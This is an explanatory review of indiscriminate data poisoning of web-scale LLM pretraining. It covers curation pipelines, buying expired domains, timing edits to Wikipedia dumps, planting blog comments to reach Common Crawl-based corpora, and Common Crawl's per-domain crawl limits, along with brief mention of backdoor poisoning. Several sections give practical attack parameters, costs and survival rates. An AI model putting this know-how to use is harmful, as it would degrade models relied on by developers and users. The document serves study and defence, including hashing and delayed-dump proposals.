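# Indiscriminate data poisoning of web-scale pretraining

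## What indiscriminate poisoning is and how a pretraining corpus is made

A large language model learns from text that its developers did not write and mostly have never read. Much of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Indiscriminate data poisoning is the deliberate addition of bad text to this training data to make the resulting model worse in general. The attack has no hidden trigger and no particular target. Security researchers also call it availability poisoning because the attacker wants to deprive everyone of a good model, much as an attack on a server's availability deprives everyone of the service.

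Indiscriminate poisoning means corrupting training data to make a model worse in general. For example, someone might fill thousands of websites with scrambled sentences, hoping that models trained on them will predict ordinary English less well. Backdoors and targeted false claims enter the training data the same way but have narrower aims.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants through training data and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appears. They called this a "denial-of-service" attack, but it is also a backdoor, because it isn't meant to change the model's behaviour on text without the phrase. A targeted false claim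 changes what a model asserts about one subject. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues took pairs of rival firms, such as Boeing and Airbus, and mixed text favouring one of them into the training data of small models. They then tested whether the models gave a higher probability to sentences favouring that firm. This sort of attacker has good reason to keep the model working well otherwise, so that people continue to use it.

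*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes poisoning that degrades overall performance from backdoors that preserve accuracy on clean inputs. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a pretrained model, but that number does not carry over to indiscriminate poisoning. So few documents were probably enough because ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so the clean data teach the model almost nothing that contradicts the planted response. An attacker who wants to degrade a model's handling of ordinary English has to counteract what it learns from every clean document in the corpus.

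### Pretraining, tokens and loss

Pretraining is the first stage of making a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, has 151,936 entries, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At every position in the text, the model gives each token on the list a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

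The next-token loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token: 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.61 for one in a hundred. The unit is the nat. Over a text of N tokens the loss is the average

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L, and is easier to picture. A model with a perplexity of 7.4 is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose evenly among 7.4 tokens. A loss of 2.00 nats gives a perplexity of 7.39 and a loss of 2.01 gives 7.46, so a rise of 0.01 nats is a rise of about 1% in perplexity.

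Developers measure the loss on text that they have kept out of training. When they also have good reason to believe that text is free of poison, the result is the clean held-out loss. This matters because a test set from a poisoned crawl would itself contain poison, and a model that had learned to predict poison would look better on it than it is.

### From web page to training text

The curation pipeline turns raw web pages into training text. It begins with a crawler, a program that fetches pages and saves copies. Many developers use the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that publishes its crawls for free. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the June crawl ran from 2 to 18 June and captured 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts. It included 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, a little under a quarter of the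 total. The October 2026 archive is about the same size, at 2.16 billion pages. An extraction tool then strips away menus, adverts and code and keeps the readable text. The compressed June archive takes up 82.68 TiB, and the plain text from it takes up 5.69 TiB.

The steps after that are easiest to follow in the Olmo 3 model family, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and processing code along with the models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from 104 Common Crawl archives that run from mid-2013 to the end of 2024. The table shows how many web documents were left after each step, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

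| Step | Documents left (billions) | Share of previous step | Share of all extracted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 | | 100% |
| Rule-based and language filters | 38.7 | 15% | 15% |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 | 33% | 5.1% |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 | 77% | 3.9% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | 99% | 3.8% |
| Selection for the training mix | 3.15 | 32% | 1.2% |

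The simplest rules removed the most documents. Length limits removed about 40% of the extracted documents, rules against too many symbols another 22%, and rules against internal repetition another 13%. A blocklist of spam and adult addresses removed less than 1%. Deduplication, which deletes repeated text, removed so much partly because the archives overlap. A crawler that visits an unchanged page in ten different years saves it ten times. Deleting repeated passages eliminated few whole documents but 14% of the remaining text.

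These shares are averages over everything the crawler saved, so they don't give the inclusion probability, which is the chance that text placed on a particular web page ends up in the final training corpus. Deduplication is unlikely to remove a page of original prose, while the length limit removes a near-empty page regardless of who wrote it. The inclusion probability for planted text could therefore be much higher or much lower than 1.2%.

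The last step in the table is mixing, where developers decide how much of each kind of text the model will see. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the surviving web pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers by the score of a quality classifier. To find good proportions, they used proxy runs, training many tiny models on different mixtures as stand-ins for the large one. They then discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of each topic and allowed the best-scoring pages to appear up to seven times. The count of 3.15 billion may include some repeats, since the same tally has more code files in the mix than in the pool they came from. The finished mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, of which web pages from Common Crawl make up 76%, academic PDFs 14% and code 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together contribute 0.04%.

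*FLUX* (2026) describes Common Crawl pipelines as largely alike in their core design, although the order and severity of the steps vary. In *CuraWeb* (2026), filtering by language and removing exact copies first reduce 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion, and an address blocklist then reduces them to 39.1 billion. Reflection started with 245 billion pages for Beam and had 97 billion after it removed exact copies. The company reports the later steps in tokens. Excluding non-English pages, it cut 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion by removing near-copies, then to 19.5 trillion with rule-based filters and to 9.7 trillion with quality classifiers.

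About 9% of those tokens therefore survived, but the rate varied widely by type of page. Reflection kept 35% of the tokens on its mathematical pages and under 7% of those on general English pages. It had sorted the technical pages into separate streams early on because the usual rules would have removed 80–88% of the technical web text in its final mix. So one pipeline can keep a page that another removes, even if both have the same outline.

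The size of the finished corpus matters too, because it determines what share of the training data a given amount of planted text makes up. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion a year later, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). For 2026 models, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives about 12 trillion tokens and *Motif 3* (2026) about 12.5 trillion, with data collected through March 2026. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens by repeating parts of a corpus of 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. These totals are only roughly comparable, because developers split text into tokens differently. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under the other tokenizers its developers tried.

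Roughly 70% of the Motif 3 corpus comes from Nvidia's public Nemotron datasets. Reusing public datasets is economical, but poison in a popular one would reach every model trained on it.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. For 27 of them, the developers had published the weights but little of the data or code. The documentation gave sufficient information about corpus size for 23 of these releases, but about how the developers had acquired the data for only five. None gave enough detail for anyone else to reproduce the corpus. Evidence about curation comes mainly from the few open pipelines, and it is a reasonable assumption, but still an assumption, that it holds for the others.

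### The attacker and what the attack requires

The attacker in this literature is an outsider who can publish or edit web pages but cannot access the developer's systems. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, assume a relatively unskilled person with few resources who can change the content at a small number of web addresses. This person may know the published list of addresses in a dataset but has no inside knowledge of the people who compile or download it. Graf and colleagues assume a still weaker attacker, who uses the web as any visitor or site owner does and does not know which pages a crawler will fetch. This attacker has no access to training code, data or model weights, but can use the filtering tools that developers have made public. A dishonest employee or an intruder in the company's network would be a much stronger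 attacker.

Such an outsider needs entry, survival and quantity. Entry means that the text stands on a page which a crawler fetches, and that the extraction tool keeps it. Survival means that it passes the filters, the deduplication and the final selection. Graf and colleagues treat these as a chain of probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable).

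The first factor is the chance that the attacker can place text on a given page, the second is the chance that the text appears in the crawler's extracted output, and the third is the chance that it gets through curation. The factors multiply, so if each were one in ten, one attempt in a thousand would succeed.

The poison rate, written ε, is the share of training tokens that come from the attacker. Graf and colleagues estimate inclusion by document rather than by token, and the question-and-answer comments in their simulation average 37.5 words. A long article with one such comment underneath counts as a poisoned document, although other people wrote nearly all of its words. A document share can therefore be many times larger than the corresponding poison rate. A poison rate of 0.1% would mean about 5.9 billion tokens from the attacker in the Olmo 3 mix and about 24 billion in Beam's training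 run.

The central question is how high ε has to be, and the evidence from noisy data points both ways. Carlini and colleagues note that large neural networks are extremely resilient to random noise in their training labels, but that minuscule amounts of adversarial noise can cause targeted mistakes. An outsider would need an enormous quantity of text if text aimed at general damage behaves like random noise, but far less if a clever attacker can make it behave like targeted poison.

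### What counts as measurable harm

Poison has done measurable harm if a developer could detect a difference between the poisoned model and an otherwise identical model trained without the poison. The poisoned model may have a higher loss on clean held-out data, score lower on benchmarks, or need more computation to reach the same quality.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, come closest to measuring what users care about, but they detect small effects poorly. Ettinger and colleagues found that small models can score no better than chance on some tasks and that the gaps between them are hard to tell from noise. They dropped several yes-or-no benchmarks because models tended to swing between the more common and the less common answer. Held-out loss averages over very many predictions and changes more smoothly, so developers often use it to judge data.

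A change in loss can be converted into an equivalent amount of training computation. Reflection trains a series of models of increasing size on its standard data and fits a curve to their loss, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the amount of training computation, b is negative, and c is the floor that the loss approaches. When a change to the data changes a model's loss, the company uses the curve to find how much computation the standard recipe would have needed to reach the new loss. It divides that amount by the computation it actually used to get the compute efficiency. Reflection treats changes of less than about 5% as noise from random seeds and sampling.

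Assume, only for illustration, that b is −0.15 and that the model's loss is 0.5 nats above the floor. Poison that raises the loss by 0.01 nats would then lower compute efficiency by about 12%, and the 5% noise limit would correspond to a rise of about 0.004 nats. A developer who ran the comparison could therefore detect a change in perplexity of well under 1%, which no user would notice.

It could also use a lot of extra computation. Reflection pretrained Beam in just under four weeks on 6,144 processors, so 5% more computation would have occupied the entire cluster for more than a day. But developers gain and lose more than that through their own choices. For example, Reflection's own quality classifier gave 1.35 times the compute efficiency of a widely used open one on general web text, with the rest of the recipe unchanged.

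## Expired domains and snapshot timing

An outsider who wants to poison a corpus first has to get text into it. Carlini and colleagues noticed that most research on poisoning assumed the attacker could already change the training data. Their paper, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, described two ways an outsider could do this. Split-view poisoning changes what a web address serves after a dataset has listed it and before users download the content. Frontrunning poisoning edits a public page just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot saves the edit before anyone reverts it. In both attacks, the attacker knows in advance which pages will enter the dataset, unlike someone who publishes text on the open web and hopes a crawler collects it.

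### Datasets that are lists of addresses

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and don't include the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion addresses, each with a caption. The images would take up several hundred terabytes, and republishing them could breach copyright or privacy rules. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download the images from the original sites, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list, and the sites change in the meantime.

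Domain names make this gap easy to exploit because site owners only lease them and have to keep renewing. If an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and control every address under it. The new owner doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset, since every download after the purchase fetches whatever the site now serves. But the new owner can't edit the captions or add addresses to the list, so the attack affects only entries on lapsed domains.

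Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets to find out how many entries an attacker could control by buying expired domains. Three were older collections of photographs of people, mostly celebrities, and the other seven contained captioned images. The researchers looked up every domain name four times, from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar offered it for sale, and excluded names that squatters already held. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on domains.

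The share of images ranged from 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset. A table in the 2024 version of the paper gives somewhat lower minimums for the same ten datasets, from 0.01% to 0.61%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The figures shown here for six of the ten come from that table.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
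|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains because the owners have had longer to let them lapse. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for about $60 a year. New datasets are also vulnerable. When COYO-700M came out during the study, on 30 August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, so some of the earliest ones had gone stale before publication.

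A takeover matters only if people still download the dataset. The researchers bought six domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most images and three at random, and logged requests from August 2022 onwards. They answered each image request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nothing. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, contacted all six domains, and made at least half its requests for images in that dataset. By this strict test, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

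Researchers found no sign that anyone had bought expired domains to poison these datasets. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different images from those they served when the dataset was released. In Conceptual Captions 3M, only one domain met both criteria when they compared images by appearance, and its new owner was answering every image request with an advert. In LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed, but none of the domains they sampled looked malicious.

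*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* simulated the effect of buying expired domains by swapping images in a copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it to match pictures to captions. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model give a chosen picture a chosen wrong label for 60% of the targets. Replacing the same number of images made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene in over 90% of cases. The experiment tested only these targeted mistakes, not whether the model got worse at anything else. The paper's threshold of 0.01% comes from earlier work on targeted attacks and backdoors, so it doesn't carry over to indiscriminate poisoning either.

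### Predicting when Wikipedia saves an article

Anyone can edit Wikipedia. Of the bad edits that volunteers catch, they undo half within about five minutes, so a vandal who edits at a random moment is unlikely to affect a dataset. Developers normally download periodic snapshots, known as dumps, because Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site. But if a dump saves a bad edit, the edit stays in that dump even if a volunteer reverts it a minute later.

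An attacker then needs to know when the dump will save a given article. In 2022, when Carlini and colleagues studied the process, a dump of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and the 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each working through its own block of articles in the order of their ID numbers. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published live statistics that showed when a dump had started, and the programs ran at nearly the same speed each time. So an article's place in the last dump predicts its place in the next one:

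t̂ᵢ = t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where t̂ᵢ is the predicted time for article i, t₀ is the start of the current dump, and the terms marked "prev" are the corresponding times for the previous dump. If the previous dump saved an article five hours after it started, and the new one starts at midnight, the prediction is 5 a.m.

The dumps don't record when they saved each article, so the researchers estimated the times from the public list of edits. If a dump includes an article's 4 a.m. edit but not its 6 a.m. edit, the program must have saved the article between those times. A single article's edits are often several days apart, but each program saves articles in ID order, so neighbouring articles can narrow the interval. An edit included in one article sets the earliest possible time for all later articles, and an edit left out of an article sets the latest possible time for all earlier ones.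 The researchers fitted a straight line through these intervals. On average, its estimates were at most 27 minutes off, and using them to predict the next dump usually added an error of up to about half an hour. An attacker could therefore expect to predict when an article would be saved to within about an hour.

How much an hour matters depends on how quickly volunteers undo bad edits. To measure this, the researchers searched all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 for reversions, which they identified by words in the editors' comments, such as "rv". They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it. About 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the bad edit.

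A malicious edit can fail because it comes after the dump has saved the article, or because it comes so early that a volunteer removes it in time. The researchers put both into one estimate. If the attacker makes every edit at the predicted time plus some fixed shift a, then the share of edits that end up in the dump is at least

A(a) = (1/|D|) × Σ [1 − p_rev(t̂ᵢ + a, tᵢ^high)] × [1 − late(t̂ᵢ + a, tᵢ^low)].

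The sum runs over D, the set of articles. p_rev is the chance that a volunteer reverts the edit before tᵢ^high, the latest time at which the dump could have saved the article. The function late equals 1 if the edit comes after tᵢ^low, the earliest such time, and 0 otherwise. Using the latest time in p_rev and the earliest in late makes the estimate deliberately low. The best value of a gave 0.065, so the paper claims that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles.

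The figure is easier to interpret as the chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the dump. To poison 6.5% of the articles, the attacker would have to edit all of them within a day, and the researchers acknowledge that Wikipedia would limit the rate of edits and ban the accounts long before that. They also chose the shift a with hindsight, which helps the attacker slightly. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and an attacker who cares about a few hundred articles could keep trying. They also measured only edits that somebody eventually reverted. A bad edit that nobody notices appears in every later dump, regardless of when it was made.

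The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and estimated that 22 of those Wikipedias were more exposed than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to save and change less between dumps, so their snapshot times can be predicted more accurately. All of these estimates come from passive measurement, since the researchers made no edits and never tried the attack.

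### What the attacks mean for text

Split-view poisoning depends on the user fetching the page again, but developers who train on Common Crawl use its stored copies. Buying a domain in 2026 therefore does not change archives from 2025 and earlier, including all those used for Olmo 3. The 2024 version of the paper lists a dataset made for a language model, Falcon RefinedWeb, with 0.24% of its entries on expired domains and at least 0.02% on domains that could be bought for $1,000 in total. Those entries are exposed only when users fetch the linked material themselves.

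A domain bought today could still affect later crawls. If the crawler returns to the old addresses, it will save whatever the new owner serves there. Crawlers often do return, and a large share of the addresses in Common Crawl's June 2026 archive had been visited before. Deduplication wouldn't remove the new text as a copy of the old, because the two differ. But the attacker can't be certain that the text will be included, because nobody publishes a list of the pages that the next crawl will fetch, and the text has to pass the same filters as everyone else's. The expired domain's advantage over any other website the attacker owns is that crawlers may already know its addresses. The percentages for image datasets don't apply here, since an attacker can put as many new pages on a domain as the crawler will take. Nobody has measured how much text from re-registered domains reaches a finished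 corpus.

Frontrunning carries over to text more directly because developers train on Wikipedia's dumps, but Wikipedia's small share of the training data limits the attack. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. An attacker who poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles would therefore poison 0.0044% of all documents, or about one in 23,000.

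The limit is just as tight in tokens. An attacker who rewrote every word of Wikipedia and Wikibooks would poison only 0.04% of the Olmo 3 mix, or about 2.4 billion tokens. Rewriting every word of 6.5% of the articles would poison about 0.0026%, or 154 million tokens. Ordinary bad text at that rate could hardly change the loss on general English detectably. To do so, the poison would need a far larger effect per token than the text it replaced.

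Wikipedia once made up a larger share of training data. According to Carlini and colleagues, it supplied over 75% of the words that Google used to train BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020. The same 6.5% of articles would have been up to about 5% of BERT's training text and 0.1% of the Pile. Today, developers still rely more heavily on Wikipedia for languages with little other text online. Multilingual BERT's training text came entirely from the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Someone trying to damage a model's general ability in one small language could poison a much larger share of the training text in that language than the English figures suggest, and that language's Wikipedia is often easier to frontrun.

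### Defences and what has changed

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The maintainer computes a hash for each image when compiling the dataset and publishes it next to the address. The downloader hashes each file received and discards it if the two hashes don't match. This stops the attack, provided the image was clean when the maintainer hashed it.

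Before the study, only PubFig and FaceScrub came with such hashes, and most of the popular scripts for downloading them ignored the hashes. After Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers, six datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged, an option to check hashes. COYO-700M had a looser fingerprint designed to tolerate resizing and compression, but an attacker can fool it. Three datasets from 2023, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came out after the first version of the paper and had no hashes.

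Some of this reluctance comes from the usable data that would be lost. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals byte for byte. Most of the other online images had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a site recompressing its files. Strict checking would discard them anyway and leave the user with a third of the dataset. The hashes in LAION-400M were left optional for this reason.

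The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so doesn't reveal a new weakness. The researchers replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Both points are fair for images, but a hash can't protect text from a general crawl, because there is no trusted earlier copy of a new page to compare it with. The researchers make the same point about Common Crawl. They mention the idea of trusting only content that appears on many independent sites, but that rule would throw out most original writing, which appears on only one.

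*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* proposes that Wikipedia defend against frontrunning by saving its articles in random order over a full day. An attacker would then have to keep a bad edit in place for up to 24 hours, while volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to remove one. By the paper's calculation, this would protect 89.5% of articles and leave 10.5% exposed. The paper estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of articles without this defense, but that estimate is deliberately low, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much random order would help.

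The other proposal is more thorough. Wikipedia would take the snapshot, wait a day, apply any reversions that trusted editors had made in the meantime, and then publish. Of the bad edits that volunteers eventually revert, they catch about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. Neither proposal would catch a subtle edit that volunteers overlook, and both would work less well on articles that few people watch.

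Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out, but the paper doesn't report any change to the dumps. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of the system to make it more reliable (*Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker). In January 2026, it decided to publish the new exports alongside the old dumps and to stop the second run of each month, which started on the 20th (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). An attacker now has twelve chances a year instead of twenty-four. The old system still produces the file of current articles, a natural source of training text, and the staff said they had no plan to remove it. If that system still goes through articles in ID order, the timing method from 2022 should still work on it.

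For the new exports, software copies page changes from a live stream into a table and writes the export from that table, with a target delay of at most two days according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement an Airflow job that runs and publishes the XML dumps* (2023) describes an early test in which engineers gave the program a single cut-off date for a whole wiki. If the finished version works the same way, the attacker no longer has to estimate a separate snapshot time for each article. But the attacker would have to make all the edits just before the cut-off, when a sudden burst is easiest to notice and Wikipedia's editing limits matter most.

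The delay before publication would give Wikimedia time to apply late reversions, as the researchers suggested, but the January decision doesn't mention such a step. The new exports come with SHA-256 checksums, which engineers added under Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). These let users confirm that they downloaded exactly the file Wikimedia published, but the checksum will still match if that file already contained a bad edit.

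Developers can also avoid the public timetable. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, sells snapshots on a schedule that the customer sets and a live feed of every change. If a developer takes a copy at an unannounced time, a frontrunner can't time an edit to land in it, and a corpus that follows the live feed will receive the reversions along with the vandalism. Ready-made copies of Wikipedia, such as the one that Wikimedia Enterprise publishes for machine learning on the data-sharing site Kaggle, are more convenient, but if a bad edit got into one, everyone who used that copy would train on it.

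## Comments and other open pages as a way into a crawl

Ordinary web pages make up far more of a modern corpus than Wikipedia does, and outsiders can write on many of them because blogs and news sites allow comments. Graf and colleagues used a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how often a planted comment would reach a finished corpus. It puts measured values into the chain of probabilities described earlier.

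### From a comment to a corpus

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive for the traces that comment software leaves in a page's code. They found comments on 3.4% of them, or about 6,200 pages.

The researchers replaced real comments with short question-and-answer pairs in saved copies of the pages, without posting anything on live sites. They then ran the altered pages through the tools that the Allen Institute for AI used to build Dolma 3. The table tracks 10,000 crawled pages through the process.

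| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 10,000 |
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 340 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 244 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 70 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 28 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 13 |

The last three steps, which make up curation, together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference. Rounding can't account for it, since the largest values that round to the published figures give only 0.14%.

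The comment has little influence on whether a page passes curation, because the filters judge whole pages and a few dozen words under an article rarely change the outcome. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed, compared with 5.5% of the altered pages. The researchers don't consider the difference significant, although it is a drop of almost a quarter. They also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but survival did not rise significantly. A filter that removed copies of whole documents made no difference either.

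### What the 0.13% measures

The figure is the chance for a page picked at random from the crawl, and 96.6% of those pages have no comments. Someone who posted only on pages with comments would have a much higher chance. By the same measurements, about 4% of their comments would reach the corpus if the sites published them all.

Graf and colleagues also treat 0.13% as a share of documents that an attacker could poison, and point out that it exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. To reach 0.13%, the attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has comments. That is about 73 million of the 2.16 billion pages Common Crawl reports for its December archive, and 2.9 million of them would survive.

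The comparison with Wikipedia also mixes two totals, since 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of the documents left after curation. Curation removes most clean pages too, so poisoned pages would make up more than 0.13% of the finished corpus. With filters like Olmo 3's, about 9% of all pages would survive, and the attacker's share of the remaining documents would be roughly 1.5%. But reaching that share would require comments on every open page in every archive the developer uses, including archives saved before the attack began.

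Both percentages are shares of documents, so the poisoned share of the text would be far lower. A planted comment of average length, 37.5 words, makes up less than 4% of the text on a page with a 1,000-word article.

The survival rates apply to fluent text that praises one company over another. Graf and colleagues don't report how many pages with scrambled sentences in their comments would pass the same filters. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text, which removes most garbled passages.

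### Moderation, timing and other pipelines

The greatest uncertainty is how many sites would publish the comment. A page's code doesn't show whether its owner holds new comments for approval, blocks automated posts or deletes spam later. The simulation didn't test these defenses, because it put the planted text in place of comments that the sites had already published. The researchers also posted test comments to private copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform in their data, and the comments appeared in both the saved page and the text extracted from it. But those copies used default settings that allowed anonymous comments, and many real sites require an account.

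In a separate count of 100 archive files, the paper found 372,883 pages with comment software. Only 84,429 of these (23%) let visitors comment without an account. If the 3.4% includes pages that require an account, an attacker without accounts would have an inclusion probability of about 0.03%.

The two counts don't match well enough to settle this. The August 2026 archive had 100,000 files, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). If the December 2025 archive had as many, 100 files would hold about 2.2 million pages, and 3.9% of those pages would have open forms. That is close to 3.4%, so the researchers may have counted only open pages. In either case, they didn't measure moderation, so 0.13% is better read as an upper estimate for this pipeline than as a forecast.

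Timing reduces the figure further. HALFLIFE starts with pages that the crawler has saved, so it assumes that the crawler visits after the attacker has posted. Common Crawl (2026) explained in July that its crawler estimates how fast each page changes and visits slow-changing pages less and less often. The crawler could therefore take a long time to return to an old blog post after someone comments on it. Some publishers also block crawlers from comments. Nagel's (2023) talk *Common Crawl* showed that the German newspaper *Die Zeit* barred most crawlers from its comment threads.

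Other pipelines could give quite different results. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,904 ordinary pages from 2026 crawls through their own reconstructions of three public pipelines, which kept 0.2% (DCLM), 8.7% (FineWeb) and 15.3% (C4) of the pages. In HALFLIFE, the English filters removed about 60% of the pages that reached them, but a developer building a multilingual model would want many of those pages. Without the English filters, and with the quality filter passing the same share as before, the inclusion probability would be about 0.33%.

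Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction, which could close this route but would also discard useful discussions. They also suggest giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added visitor text as riskier. These measures would discard less text, but an attacker could still get poisoned text into the crawl through sites that look trustworthy.

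### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found that advertising text doesn't reach the corpus, although advertising looks like an even easier way to put text on other people's pages. Advertising networks fill slots on millions of sites by automatic auction, and the site owner doesn't approve each advert.

None of the 1,056,481 advertising slots examined on 330,567 pages from the December archive contained a text advert. About 93% were empty placeholders, because the auction that fills a slot runs when a visitor's browser executes the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it without running them. Almost all the other slots held code that the researchers couldn't classify, and 0.15% held image banners with no readable text.

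Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers fetched 10,000 of the pages again with a full browser. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them loaded the advert in a separate frame from another site, which browsers prevent the surrounding page from reading. About 6% contained text in the page itself, but none of that text came from an advertiser. Two thirds of it was topic suggestions that Google shows when no advert fills a slot, and the rest was stray script code.

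The test covered only adverts that networks place automatically. It left out sponsored articles because publishers choose and approve them, which makes them hard to place in large numbers. But a sponsored article is part of the page's own text, so the reason automatic adverts fail doesn't apply to it.

### Pages the attacker owns

An attacker who publishes on their own website has no moderator to get past, but the crawler has to find the site and take more than a few of its pages. Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, estimated that the pages in an average monthly crawl linked to more than 25 billion different addresses, while the crawl saved about 3 billion pages, so the crawler has to choose which pages to take.

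Common Crawl's crawler finds addresses through links on public pages and through sitemaps, which are files where a site lists its own pages, as Nagel explained in reply to Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*. In a discussion started by Behrendt (2022), *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, Nagel said that about 12 million of the more than 30 million domains the crawler visited provided a sitemap that it used.

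The crawler then decides how many addresses to take from each domain. Nagel described the result as a stratified sample in his answer to Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*. The crawler treats each registered domain, such as example.org, as a separate group, and takes more addresses from domains with a higher rank. The rank comes from harmonic centrality, which measures how close a site is to other sites through links:

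H(v) = Σ 1/d(v, u),

where d(v, u) is the number of links on the shortest path between sites v and u, and the sum runs over all other sites. A site that is one link from three others and two links from ten more has a score of 3 + 10/2 = 8. According to Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*, artificial links inflate this score less easily than they inflate PageRank, an older measure that rewards links from important sites.

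The limits that Nagel gave for 2022 vary enormously with rank:

| Limit per crawl | Top domains | New or lowest-ranked domains |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| Addresses per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

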